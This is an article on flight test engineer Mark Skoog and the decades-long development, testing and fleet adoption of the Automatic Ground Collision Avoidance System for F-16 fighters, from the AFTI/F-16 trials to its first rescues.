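# Mark A. Skoog: flight research engineer and autonomy lead at NASA Armstrong

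## Skoog's early career and the accidents he set out to prevent

Mark A. Skoog is an American flight test engineer who spent about 40 years on systems that take control of an aircraft when it is about to crash. The best known is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that flies a fighter away from the ground at the last moment and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. Skoog tested an early version for the Air Force, managed the NASA project that prepared it for operational fighters, and later led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California (called Dryden until 2014).

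### Posts and employers

Published accounts give his posts at scattered dates:

- In the 1980s he investigated crash sites, according to Service to America Medals' *Mark Skoog*, a profile from an awards program for US federal employees.
- In early 1999 he was the Air Force's test director for the AFTI/F-16, a research aircraft whose initials stand for Advanced Fighter Technology Integration. The title comes from *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the text of a magazine flight report. Its writer later gave the publication date as February 1, 1999, in Aviation Week's *Stark Terror, Close Calls Highlight Navigation System Evaluations* (2019).
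- In February 2003 he was at NASA Dryden. Dewitte (2003), in *VISTA F-16 will test airborne safety system*, introduced him as technical adviser and flight test director for a system against midair collisions.
- In 2009 he was Dryden's project manager for Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT), the title on his own slides, Skoog (2009), *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*.
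- By 2019 he was principal investigator for autonomy at Armstrong, as a release from NASA shows. He still held the post in May 2021, when he gave the interview published as Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021).
- By February 2022 he had left NASA. Jump Aero (2022), a company developing an electric aircraft for emergency responders, announced him as an adviser.

Skoog moved from the Air Force to NASA sometime between early 1999 and early 2003. He told Dewitte that "we" began looking at midair collisions after the ground collision program ended in 1999, and that the first contract followed in October 2000, but this doesn't show who employed him in between. None of these accounts mentions a degree or a university.

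Jump Aero also credits him with supporting tests of the B-2 bomber and the Global Hawk, a large unmanned reconnaissance aircraft. The company does not give dates or describe his duties for either.

### Why a warning is not enough

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be looking elsewhere, wrong about which way is up, or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to CFIT.

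Disorientation can be undramatic. In one pattern that has killed F-16 and A-10 pilots, a pilot wearing night-vision goggles loses sight of the horizon during a turn, believes the wings are roughly level, and relaxes on the stick. The aircraft is actually banked steeply, and its nose is dropping.

G-LOC, loss of consciousness from the high acceleration of a hard turn, is more abrupt. The turn drives blood away from the brain, and a fighter like the F-16 can reach 9 g (nine times normal gravity) faster than the body can adapt. The best contemporary account of how engineers approached the problem is General Dynamics' *AFTI/F-16 Automated Maneuvering Attack System Test Reports/Special Technologies and Outlook* (1986), a set of conference papers from the program. In one paper, Air Force captain J. D. Howard and A. M. Johnston of General Dynamics put the time a pilot is incapacitated at 9 to 21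 seconds, with a maximum of 30.

In *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*, Kamlet (2016) reconstructed a May 2016 training flight in Arizona with the two pilots involved. The student pulled more than 8 g at full afterburner and passed out. The aircraft rolled to about 135 degrees of bank and dived, reaching Mach 1.12. The instructor radioed "recover" three times without an answer, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out as he made the last call. The Service to America Medals profile gives the dive angle as 55 degrees, so at that speed the aircraft was losing roughly 1,000 feet every second. At that rate, it would have lost about 9,000 feet during even the shortest blackout in Howard and Johnston's range.

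A cockpit warning, like the instructor's voice, works only if the pilot hears it, believes it and makes the right correction. An unconscious pilot can do none of this, and a disoriented pilot may hear the warning but pull back on the stick while upside down, which steers the aircraft toward the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Prosser and colleagues, 2011), which Skoog co-wrote, concluded that any further substantial cut in accident rates would need systems that automatically fly the aircraft out of danger.

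Howard and Johnston counted more than 50 Air Force fighters destroyed because of spatial disorientation in the 15 years before 1986, and ten aircraft and their crews lost to G-LOC in the last four of those years. According to the 1999 flight report, the Air Force had lost four or five aircraft a year to CFIT since the early 1990s, and the Swedish air force, which routinely flew at 100 feet over mountains, had lost them at about twice that rate. These categories differ, so the figures don't show a clear trend, but nothing in them suggests that the problem was going away.

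### The AFTI/F-16

Skoog became test director for an early F-16A that engineers had rebuilt to try out new fighter technology. The Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratories in Ohio managed the program, with the Army, the Navy and NASA as partners. General Dynamics, which then built the F-16, was the prime contractor. The aircraft flew at Dryden, on Edwards Air Force Base, and the Air Force ran the joint test team.

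Phase one, from June 1982 to July 1983, focused on digital flight controls. Three computers working in parallel linked the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, with separate control programs for different combat tasks. Some of these programs allowed maneuvers an ordinary aircraft cannot make, such as shifting sideways without first banking. NASA counted 118 flights in this phase, totaling a little over 177 hours. Much of the technology went into the production F-16C and D.

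Running the same program on three computers protects against one computer breaking, but not against a mistake in the program. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons* describes the tradeoff in designing a backup for such a mistake. The backup should be simple, so that it is less likely to fail too, but it must also keep the F-16, which has limited natural stability, within safe limits during the switch.

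Phase two, which began flying in July 1984, tested the Automated Maneuvering Attack System (AMAS), in which a computer flew the attack. An infrared and laser tracker followed the target, and a fire control computer worked out where the aircraft had to go and sent the result directly to the flight controls. The pilot could add to the automatic commands or override them.

The Air Force had large stocks of cheap unguided bombs. To hit anything with one, an aircraft has to be in exactly the right place at the moment of release, and a pilot who flies straight and level to get there is an easy target. AMAS was meant to release bombs during a 4 to 5 g turn as low as 200 feet above the ground. At 500 knots, an aircraft descending at only five degrees loses 200 feet in under three seconds.

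### A safety device for the tests

An earlier program had joined fire control to flight control on an F-15. The AFTI/F-16 engineers identified low altitude as a key difference in their own program, and it forced them to think much harder about safety. The flight control computers had backups, but many of the devices now sending them commands and measurements did not. There was only one fire control computer, one radar altimeter and one tracker, and a fault in any of them could, in principle, cause the aircraft to fly into the ground.

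The engineers first responded with a set of cross-checks. The flight control computers compared the navigation system's attitude readings with their own gyroscopes. The fire control computer repeatedly solved test problems with known inputs, and the automatic attack ended if the answers were invalid or stopped changing.

Behind the checks sat the automatic fly-up, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up. F. W. Gordon, Johnston and A. F. Barfield, who wrote the safety paper in the General Dynamics volume, called it "a last line of defense" against hardware and software faults. The pilot chose a minimum altitude. The computer then continually estimated how much height a fly-up would need from the aircraft's present condition, using a formula that the engineers had fitted to simulator runs at many speeds, sink rates, bank angles, roll rates and g loads. The time left was

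$$t = \frac{h - h_{\min} - \Delta h}{s}$$

where $h$ is the height above the ground, $h_{\min}$ the pilot's minimum, $\Delta h$ the height the fly-up would need, and $s$ the rate of descent. Take an aircraft 3,000 feet up and sinking at 500 feet a second, with a minimum of 500 feet and a fly-up that needs 1,500. It has two seconds left.

At five seconds, two chevrons appeared on the pilot's head-up display and began to move together. They met at zero, and the fly-up started if an automatic attack was under way. The autopilot rolled the aircraft toward level, began a 5 g pull as soon as the bank was less than 90 degrees, and stopped once the aircraft was climbing slightly with its wings nearly level. A ten-second limit covered cases, such as a stall, in which the aircraft might never reach that condition.

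Gordon, Johnston and Barfield first set the formula so that the aircraft would bottom out as close to the minimum as possible, which gave the attack system the most room. Pilots who flew it wanted more margin and got an extra second's worth of descent.

None of this was yet meant to save pilots from their own errors. In manual flight the chevrons still appeared, but the pilot had to pull up.

### From safety device to research aim

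The change began with another hazard of the same program, the risk that pilots would lose consciousness under high g (G-LOC). In air combat mode AMAS could command up to 9 g, and a pilot who isn't flying the aircraft has less chance to brace. The team already had a working fly-up, and between June 1985 and February 1986 it designed, tested and put into operation a recovery system for unconscious pilots, which first flew on February 20, 1986. Unlike the bombing fly-up, the new system also worked when the pilot was flying by hand.

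Howard and Johnston first considered ways to detect the blackout itself, including brainwave readings, infrared lasers aimed at the eye or through the skull, and a sensor that would detect the pilot letting go of the stick. They rejected them all because the medical sensors were unproven, any such system might recognize the blackout too late to recover, and none would help a pilot who was awake but disoriented. They decided to monitor only the aircraft. If it was about to descend through a minimum altitude, the autopilot would recover it, whatever the reason. That choice turned a G-LOC device into a general one, and Auto GCAS works on the same principle.

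Some details had to change for an unconscious pilot. The bombing fly-up ended in a climb, and the pilot had to take over at once, so the new version leveled off and held altitude. The engineers kept the pull at 5 g, partly because a harder pull might worsen the blackout. They also kept warnings. Centrifuge tests had shown that tones and lights shorten incapacity and that speech shortens it further, so a synthetic voice said "pullup, pullup."

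In its first flights, the system performed satisfactorily at most dive angles and speeds. It acted earlier than necessary in steep upright dives and sometimes let the aircraft descend below the floor when inverted. Howard and Johnston still wanted the system in current tactical aircraft "as soon as possible," and the F-16 fleet received a successor system 28 years later.

Later accounts agree on this origin. Kamlet, writing for NASA, described a test safety system and said the testers quickly noticed its wider promise. Aviation Week's *Complex Algorithms Enable Auto-GCAS* also starts with an autopilot and a limited collision avoidance system that the team built for safety. In 2009, Cragg reported in *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* that Skoog dated the main development from 1984, at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin. Those are the organizations'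 later names; Lockheed bought General Dynamics' fighter business in 1993.

Skoog's part in this first stage is hard to determine. None of the 13 papers in the General Dynamics volume has his name on it. The Service to America Medals profile credits Lockheed Martin with the original idea and Skoog and his team with seeing what it could do. Skoog told Aviation Week in 2021 that the work came from a core group that had helped bring digital computing into aviation in the very early 1980s. There was at least some continuity in personnel, as Barfield, who co-wrote the 1986 safety paper, was also a co-author with Skoog in 2011.

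### What Skoog says moved him

Skoog says his commitment to preventing ground collisions began at the crash sites he saw as an investigator in the 1980s. He came to believe that pilots were dying needlessly and that he knew how to prevent it. "It's my moral responsibility," he told the Service to America Medals program.

He had used nearly the same words to NASA in 2016, in remarks that the pilots' association AOPA quoted in its *Automation saves another pilot*. He spoke of meeting the families of dead pilots while knowing that the accidents were preventable, and of "a personal burden and a clear moral responsibility" to reach the people who controlled the money. That duty was mostly to persuade, which fits the history of a technology that worked in some form by 1986 but wasn't adopted for decades. He made both statements after the system had begun saving lives, and in neither did he identify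 a particular crash he had investigated.

### Knowing where the ground is

The 1986 recovery system had no information about the terrain, a large gap that its designers acknowledged. The pilot typed in a minimum altitude above sea level, so the protection depended on that choice and was useless for low flying among hills. A radar altimeter measures height only above the ground below the aircraft, and the danger is usually ahead. Howard and Johnston wanted a later version to use a stored digital map of terrain heights, but they left it out of theirs because it would have needed its own major development program.

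A stored map helps only if the computer knows accurately where the aircraft is on it. Inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations, drifts, and terrain-referenced navigation corrects that drift. The computer looks up the ground height at its estimated position and calculates what the radar altimeter should read there. It then finds the position error by comparing the calculated and actual readings along the flight path. Sandia National Laboratories' *AFTI/SITAN (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration/Sandia Inertial Terrain-Aided Navigation) final report* documents Air Force-funded flight tests of such a system on the AFTI/F-16.

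Skoog began working on terrain-referenced navigation in the late 1980s, according to *Congratulations to USGIF 2020 Achievement Award Winners!*, a blog post by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF), which gave the award, called using digital terrain for safer flying his "career-long goal" in *Award Winners & Runners-up 2020* (2020). It is unclear whether he took part in the Sandia tests, as the laboratory's summary does not mention him.

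The AFTI/F-16 went back to General Dynamics in mid-1987 to be repaired and fitted with a data link, and returned to Dryden on January 22, 1988. Its next test program began in the summer of 1991 and again involved flying at low altitude, this time to test attacks on ground targets by day and night and in bad weather.

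## Testing automatic ground collision avoidance on a research F-16 in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s, automatic ground collision avoidance protected the AFTI/F-16 while its pilots tested something else. Nobody ran it as a research program in its own right until 1998, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), a case study that Skoog co-wrote. The team still built several versions between 1990 and 1992 that used a stored map of terrain heights, which the 1986 recovery system had lacked. From 1992, the Air Force Safety Center also brought the team in on investigations of F-16 crashes that it suspected were controlled flight into terrain (CFIT).

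In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the research aircraft itself. Skoog's 2009 slides mention this in a single line, and the Service to America Medals profile adds that the system saved a test pilot's life. Neither source names the pilot or describes the flight, so it is unclear whether the pilot had lost track of the ground or a test run had gone wrong. Both accounts probably come from Skoog. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but the 2016 rescue in Arizona is much better documented.

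### Swedish money

US Air Force funding for the project ran out in 1996, and the AFTI/F-16 team looked for partners abroad. The Service to America Medals profile of Skoog credits him personally with winning Sweden's support, and quotes Patrick Stoliker, deputy director of NASA Armstrong, calling him "a traveling salesman" for the technology. Sweden had good reason to be interested because its air force had suffered losses at low altitude. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) named the F-16 and Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen as candidates for the system.

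Sweden's defense procurement agency, Försvarets Materielverk (FMV), and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) shared the cost under a collaborative agreement. It is fair to credit Sweden with helping to keep Auto GCAS going, but published accounts don't give the split. The $12 million that Penney reported in Flight International was for the two countries' next program, to prevent midair collisions.

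Team members presented three papers at an aeronautics congress in Melbourne in September 1998. The author lists identify many of the people involved:

| Employer or base | People | Part in the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFRL, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base | Donald Swihart, Arthur Barfield, L. Pineiro | Research management and funding |
| Edwards Air Force Base | Mark Skoog, R. Huffman, J. Weigelt, M. Baldonado | Flight testing |
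| Lockheed Martin | Edward Griffin, J. Fergione, J. Welch, M. Cawood, R. Turner | System integration |
| FMV | Bertil Brannstrom, M. Ferm | Swedish funding and participation |
| Saab | J. Lovgren | Joint development of the system |

NASA Dryden was also a partner. Kevin Prosser, a test pilot with the AFTI team at Edwards, wrote an early report on false alarms and flew the demonstration described below.

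### How the system worked in 1998

The fullest public description is Aviation Week's *Automatic GCAS*, whose writer, a former Air Force flight test engineer, flew in the back seat. An F-16 reference site reproduces the article as *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. The system repeated the first four of these steps continuously:

1. It located the aircraft. Satellite and inertial navigation supplied a position, and the computer checked it by comparing radar altimeter readings with the stored map. When the aircraft was upside down the radar altimeter lost the ground, and the software relied on the inertial system's altitude.
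2. It scanned the stored terrain near the aircraft's path, choosing the area according to how the aircraft was maneuvering. It then compressed the result to a two-dimensional profile, height against distance. Skoog's slides, which describe the 2009 version, show the method: the computer sorted the terrain points into bands by distance and kept only the highest in each. This errs toward caution, since a peak off to one side counts as if it stood straight ahead.
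3. It simulated a recovery beginning at that moment. The simulation allowed for fuel burned, the weight and drag of weapons, and the computer's own processing delays. It modeled the roll to wings level in full, with three directions of movement and three of rotation, and switched to a simpler two-dimensional model for the pull-up.
4. It computed the time left before the aircraft would break through a minimum height above the terrain, which the pilot had selected.
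5. Five seconds before a fly-up, closing chevrons appeared on the head-up display, as in the 1980s. When they met, a flashing X appeared and a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!"
6. The autopilot flew the same basic roll and 5 g pull as the 1980s fly-up, rolling at 180 degrees a second. If the aircraft was inverted with its nose down, the autopilot first pushed the nose toward the sky at negative 1 g. If it was too slow to sustain 5 g, the autopilot used the steepest wing angle it could.
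7. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the system disengaged and the voice said "You got it!" If the aircraft lacked the speed to climb, the voice called for power.

The simulation in the third step replaced the formula that engineers had fitted to simulator runs in the 1980s. Part of its job was to calculate how much speed the aircraft could trade for height in the climb. Ignoring drag and thrust, the gain is

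$$\Delta h = \frac{v_1^2 - v_2^2}{2g}$$

where $v_1$ is the speed at the start, $v_2$ the speed at the end and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Slowing from 500 to 400 knots is worth about 4,000 feet. A heavily loaded aircraft has more drag and gets less, so the stores on the wings matter to the timing.

The recovery was deliberately violent. Skoog saw no reason to make it gentler, since the aircraft lost height during every fraction of a second it spent rolling. "Pilots will get their heads banged against the canopy," he warned the Aviation Week writer before the flight. During one recovery, a spare data cartridge bigger than a videocassette broke out of its compartment, hit the canopy and slammed down between the two cockpits.

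### Why an early alarm gets ignored

A fighter pilot on a low-level mission deliberately points the aircraft at the ground many times in a flight. An alarm set to warn early sounds on most of those occasions, when the pilot is in full control and about to pull up. The pilot learns that the alarm usually means nothing, and can't tell a necessary warning from the others by its sound.

In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998), Huffman, Skoog and colleagues considered nuisance warnings the main weakness of existing systems. Pilots ignored the warnings or switched the equipment off, and controlled flight into terrain remained the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft loss despite a decade of work. Only one criterion then existed for distinguishing valid warnings from nuisance warnings, and the paper showed how to apply it to a collision avoidance system.

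The team had derived the limit from flight tests. Pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and started a manual recovery as late as they were comfortable doing so. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers spot recoveries that a pilot had started earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues date these flights to 1997, although their reference list gives 1996 for Prosser's report on the criteria.

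Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The AFTI team defined it by time, which works much better across different dives because no single height suits both slow and fast descents. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descending at 100 feet a second covers 150 feet, while one descending at 900 feet a second covers 1,350.

The tests suggested that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to maneuver, and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. Aviation Week loosely described the 1.5 seconds as the time before impact, which can't be literally right for a steep dive because a pull-up started that late would fail.

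Niedober and colleagues concluded from the 1.5-second figure that a warning early enough to be useful will always be a nuisance. Earlier research had found that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, so a useful warning has to come at least two seconds before the last safe moment. Automating the recovery removes the pilot's reaction time. The 1.5 seconds then has to cover the system's own uncertainty about the aircraft's position, the map and the simulated recovery.

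The argument seems sound, though both figures are generalizations about pilots. The 1.5 seconds came from pilots who knew they were flying at a hillside for a test. Someone less practiced would probably pull up sooner, so a fly-up timed to the test pilots' limit should bother them even less.

The five-second chevrons come far too early by this measure, but in practice they showed pilots what the system was about to do. Prosser removed them from his display for low-level flying because they were a distraction. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), which Skoog co-wrote with Lyons, Ho and others, reports on interviews with 15 test pilots. The pilots valued the chevrons for letting them anticipate a fly-up, but worried that pilots might use them as a guide to flying closer to the ground. Their main reason for trusting Auto GCAS was that it avoided false alarms.

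The program's design rules are, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes third because the system cannot do so if pilots have switched it off.

### The 1998 flights

The joint team made 29 flights and more than 350 test maneuvers, finishing in the fall of 1998. The aircraft was a two-seat F-16D. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) described it as representative of production aircraft. Aviation Week identified it as a Block 25, an older production batch, with updated electronics. Flight Daily News called it a Block 50, perhaps because of those updates.

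The team wanted to know whether the system would prevent crashes and whether it would interfere with ordinary missions. The tests involved diving at the ground and at mountainsides, so they needed their own safeguards. Engineers in a mobile control room watched the aircraft's speed, dive angle, bank, distance from terrain and time to fly-up, and called an abort if any value passed a preset limit. Pilots could also abort by squeezing the gun trigger in either seat, which started a fly-up immediately. They did this whenever a run passed what they called their comfort level.

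Raising the selected minimum altitude gave further protection. On many runs, the system avoided an imaginary surface hundreds or thousands of feet above the real ground. For dives straight at a mountainside, no pilot in the program would set the minimum below 100 feet.

Prosser's demonstration for Aviation Week included re-enactments of three kinds of fatal accident, among them the crash of a disoriented pilot wearing night-vision goggles. With the minimum set at 500 feet, the fly-up left the aircraft climbing about 600 feet above a dry lakebed.

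Another test reproduced an accident in which the pilot dropped a bomb, pulled up, rolled and looked back over a shoulder to watch the impact while the nose fell. The dive steepened to 28 degrees instead of the planned 20, the control room called an abort, and Prosser squeezed the trigger about a second before the automatic fly-up was due. Other air traffic prevented a second try, so the flight produced no automatic fly-up for that accident scenario.

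The last was a simulated G-LOC. Prosser rolled into a 5 g turn at 20,250 feet and let go of the controls, as an unconscious pilot would. By about 12,200 feet the aircraft was doing 530 knots, with its nose 55 degrees below the horizon and its wings still banked about 110 degrees. The system recovered it 280 feet above the minimum, which the team had set at a conservative 6,000 feet. An earlier attempt was aborted because the aircraft exceeded the test's speed limit.

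To look for nuisance fly-ups, Prosser set the minimum at 50 feet and flew about 200 feet above the desert at up to 560 knots. He crossed power lines and rolled upside down to pull the aircraft down the far side of ridges. The system never interrupted him. With the minimum raised to 200 feet, dipping slightly below the protected height above a peak produced only a brief bump. Flying straight at a slope the team had named GCAS Mountain produced a full recovery of more than 5 g.

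The writer judged the system about 95 percent ready. Skoog still wanted faster processors and possibly a second navigation source, though the team had seen no processor trouble until the aircraft approached 800 knots. These results are encouraging, but most of the detail comes from a one-hour demonstration. Aviation Week did not report how many of the 350-odd maneuvers ended above the selected minimum, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the article.

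### Who has the controls during a fly-up

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and the team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Discussions with F-22 test pilots and tests over varied terrain changed the engineers' minds. Skoog told Aviation Week that even a slight override in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below the minimum altitude. In high-g fly-ups, a 0.3-second override had made the aircraft lose hundreds of additional feet.

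The team therefore locked the pilot out in roll and yaw during a fly-up, so that a startled twitch to one side no longer had any effect. Roll matters because a 5 g pull lifts the aircraft fully only when the wings are level; at 60 degrees of bank, only half of that pull is upward. The pilot could still add to the pull, up to the aircraft's limits, and could switch the system off at any moment, either with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

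The simulated G-LOC run gives an idea of the stakes. Aviation Week put the descent rate at about 900 feet a second when the fly-up began. A delay of 0.3 seconds at that rate costs

$$0.3\ \text{s} \times 900\ \text{ft/s} = 270\ \text{ft}$$

and the measured margin was 280 feet, which would leave ten. This is an illustration that combines two separate reports, Skoog's account of the override tests and the figures from one demonstration run. Nobody flew the two together. The 900 feet a second is also close to the aircraft's total speed, and with the nose 55 degrees down the vertical part would be nearer 730, for a loss of about 220 feet. On the other hand, the sum counts only the delay. A wrong input also turns the aircraft away from the recovery, and the autopilot then has to undo it.

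Test pilots came to accept the arrangement. Of those surveyed for the case study, 65 percent chose level seven on a ten-level scale of automation as the highest they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS. At that level the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Of the 15 engineers surveyed, 80 percent chose the same level. Both groups knew the system well, and Niedober and colleagues cautioned that pilots who didn't know it well might still resist it.

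## From test aircraft to operational fighters, and the honors that followed

Sixteen years passed between the 1998 flights and the first operational F-16s with Auto GCAS. Mark Wilkins, a retired Air Force colonel working on aviation safety for the Pentagon, told FlightGlobal that the 1998 software still had a few bugs. Those bugs don't explain the whole delay. For about half of that time, nobody was making a serious effort to put the system into service. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the start of that effort to early 2007.

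### Why the Air Force waited

Money was one reason. US funding had already run out in 1996, and Patrick Stoliker of NASA Armstrong recalled later periods when cancellation looked likely.

Pilots were another obstacle. Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Service to America Medals that they didn't want to give up control and expected nuisance alerts. The F-16's earlier warnings had given them some reason to expect such alerts. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the Air Force had added six different warning systems without changing the accident rate per flight hour.

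Bad statistics also held the program back, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. The Air Force halted work based on data about disoriented pilots flying into terrain, though the magazine doesn't date the decision. In 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, went to AFRL to review the program and found that the accident study counted crashes without the hours flown, so it couldn't show how often a given kind of crash happened. Mapes checked the accident reports, obtained the flying hours and redid the analysis. He found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

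Less than a year later, Mapes presented the case at a military safety summit in Destin, Florida. He estimated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in replacement aircraft. Skoog put the return at 23 to 1 in his 2009 slides. Neither account shows the arithmetic. The system needed no new sensors, and on F-16s with digital flight controls it was almost entirely a software change.

In 2005 the Pentagon set a goal of cutting controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) by 75 percent. According to Whitcomb and colleagues, the under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness then created a Defense Safety Oversight Council, the council set up nine task forces, and a working group under one of them recommended Auto GCAS. Airman Magazine credits Mapes with winning approval, but the summary by Whitcomb and colleagues mentions only the council and its groups, so it is hard to tell how much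 of this he brought about.

According to Skoog's slides, Auto GCAS could have prevented five deaths and seven accidents since the project began. On June 22, 2009, Capt. George Houghton flew an F-16 into the ground while practicing steep strafing attacks at night. He did not pull up despite alerts from three cockpit systems and urgent calls from a ground controller. Wilkins said in an interview that Auto GCAS would have saved him. By then the Air Force had approved funding to install it, although two months before the interview Air Combat Command had mistakenly described the technology as shelved.

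### The ACAT project

The project that prepared Auto GCAS for the fleet was Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT), also called the Fighter Risk Reduction Project. It aimed to move the technology into production quickly and to build the software in modules that other aircraft could reuse. The partners divided the work roughly as follows:

- The Defense Safety Oversight Council had recommended the system and represented the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
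- AFRL managed the research. Its program manager was Donald Swihart.
- Lockheed Martin designed the software and integrated it with the aircraft, under Edward Griffin.
- NASA Dryden led the joint test team, maintained the Air Force's F-16D and supplied the chief pilot, according to R&D World's *Award-winning Design*. Skoog was NASA's project manager.
- The Air Force Flight Test Center took part in the tests and then took over the aircraft for production testing.

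Accounts differ on who led the overall program. NASA credits Dryden, as does Air & Space Forces Magazine for the early years. Whitcomb and his colleagues, including Skoog, describe the program as AFRL's. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Dryden ran the flying and AFRL ran the larger research effort.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Airman Magazine defines the program's three ordered requirements more fully:

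1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation without the system acting.
3. Prevent collisions.

The order matters when the requirements conflict. If the computer's position data looks wrong, the aircraft may be about to hit a hill, or it may be flying safely while the computer wrongly places it inside one. If preventing collisions came first, the system would pull up in both cases, perhaps into another aircraft. According to Skoog's slides, the system may maneuver only with "reasonable certainty" that doing so won't make things worse. The designers accepted that the system would sometimes do nothing before a crash it might have prevented.

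The second requirement takes priority over the third because real emergencies are rare. To use invented numbers, if one flight in 1,000 had a false fly-up and one in 100,000 had a real emergency, pilots would see a hundred false fly-ups for every rescue, and many would switch the system off.

Burns said test pilots preferred to pull up about 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment, so the team designed Auto GCAS to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before it. An alert pilot should therefore have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds before the system acts. At a descent rate of 500 feet a second, the system's margin is only 125 to 400 feet.

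### The flight tests of 2009 and 2010

Engineers wanted the tests to show how much error the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed, whether recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body could tolerate, and whether the system prevented collisions without disturbing missions. The test plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, upright and inverted flight, and different loads under the wings.

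Skoog's team simulated every run before flying it. The first runs left the crew at least four seconds to recover the aircraft themselves if the system did nothing. For re-enactments of real accidents, the team cut this to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, and stopped sooner if the crew reached their comfort limit.

NASA pilot Nils Larsen made the last flight between Edwards, Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada with Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer who had worked on the design since 1989. Canney saw dirt coming up off the desert floor and noticed no nuisance activations. The flight also included re-enactments of accidents.

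Published totals for the tests are mostly consistent. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) gives 103 flights, more than 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries. Airman Magazine gives the same number of flights and a more exact count of the recoveries, 1,670 fly-ups. The "over 2500" recoveries on Skoog's slides come from 22 years of work on the older AFTI/F-16, before the ACAT flights began. Skoog's schedule had the flying finish in March 2010, but NASA put its completion in August and Airman Magazine in the fall.

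Airman Magazine also reports that none of the 1,670 fly-ups failed, without defining a failure. When $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{1670} \approx 0.18\%$$

This is strong evidence for the conditions the team tested, but weaker evidence about combat squadrons, because the test crews had simulated each run and chosen terrain they knew well.

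### How many crashes could it prevent?

In April 2009 Skoog said on a Pentagon web radio program that the system could have prevented 98 percent of all the F-16's accidents. The figure must apply only to CFIT accidents, as it does in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, since CFIT causes only 26 percent of aircraft losses. The figure came from a 1998 evaluation. The team had studied the accident history with the Air Force Safety Center to work out which crashes the system could have stopped.

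Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, so preventing 98 percent of these crashes would prevent about 74 percent of pilot deaths, if the 98 percent figure also holds for fatal crashes.

The Service to America Medals profile gives 95 percent for CFIT in military flying and attributes it only to "tests." The largest claim comes from USGIF, the geospatial foundation, which says the team tested the system against every category of CFIT accident and found that it would have prevented "every one." This may mean every category, so the system could still have missed a few individual accidents. I would put most weight on the 98 percent because its origin is the clearest, but it is still a judgment about past crashes, and it assumes that the system is on and that its map and position data are good.

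### Into service

In September 2014 the Air Force began retrofitting its Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s with Auto GCAS. The system made its first rescue in November, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack. It saved a second pilot less than two months later, over the Mediterranean. He wrote to AFRL that he had known the pilots killed in the two most recent F-16 crashes, and that earlier installation might have saved both. They were Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot who crashed into the Gulf of Mexico on November 6, and Capt. William Dubois, who died in the Middle East on December 1.

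Skoog told Kamlet that pilot opinion reversed completely within weeks. Payton, too, thought the first rescue changed a lot of minds.

Older F-16s took longer because their flight control computers were analog. "There was no software to modify," Burns said. AFRL designed digital processor cards to add to those computers, and Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's Block 30 aircraft to get the system in 2020.

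### The rescue over Arizona

*Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dates the Arizona rescue to May 5, 2016. A foreign student pilot was flying out of Tucson against his instructor, Maj. Luke O'Sullivan, in his first exercise where two fighters pass head-on and then try to outmaneuver each other. The student blacked out in the turn after the pass, and his aircraft dived. O'Sullivan tried to follow, but it pulled away and he lost sight of it. By his last radio call, he was only hoping not to see an impact.

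Airman Magazine estimates that the student had less than four seconds to live when the system acted. He woke to O'Sullivan's voice in his helmet, at first thought he was in bed, then cut the throttle to idle. Lockheed Martin says he also added to the automatic pull-up.

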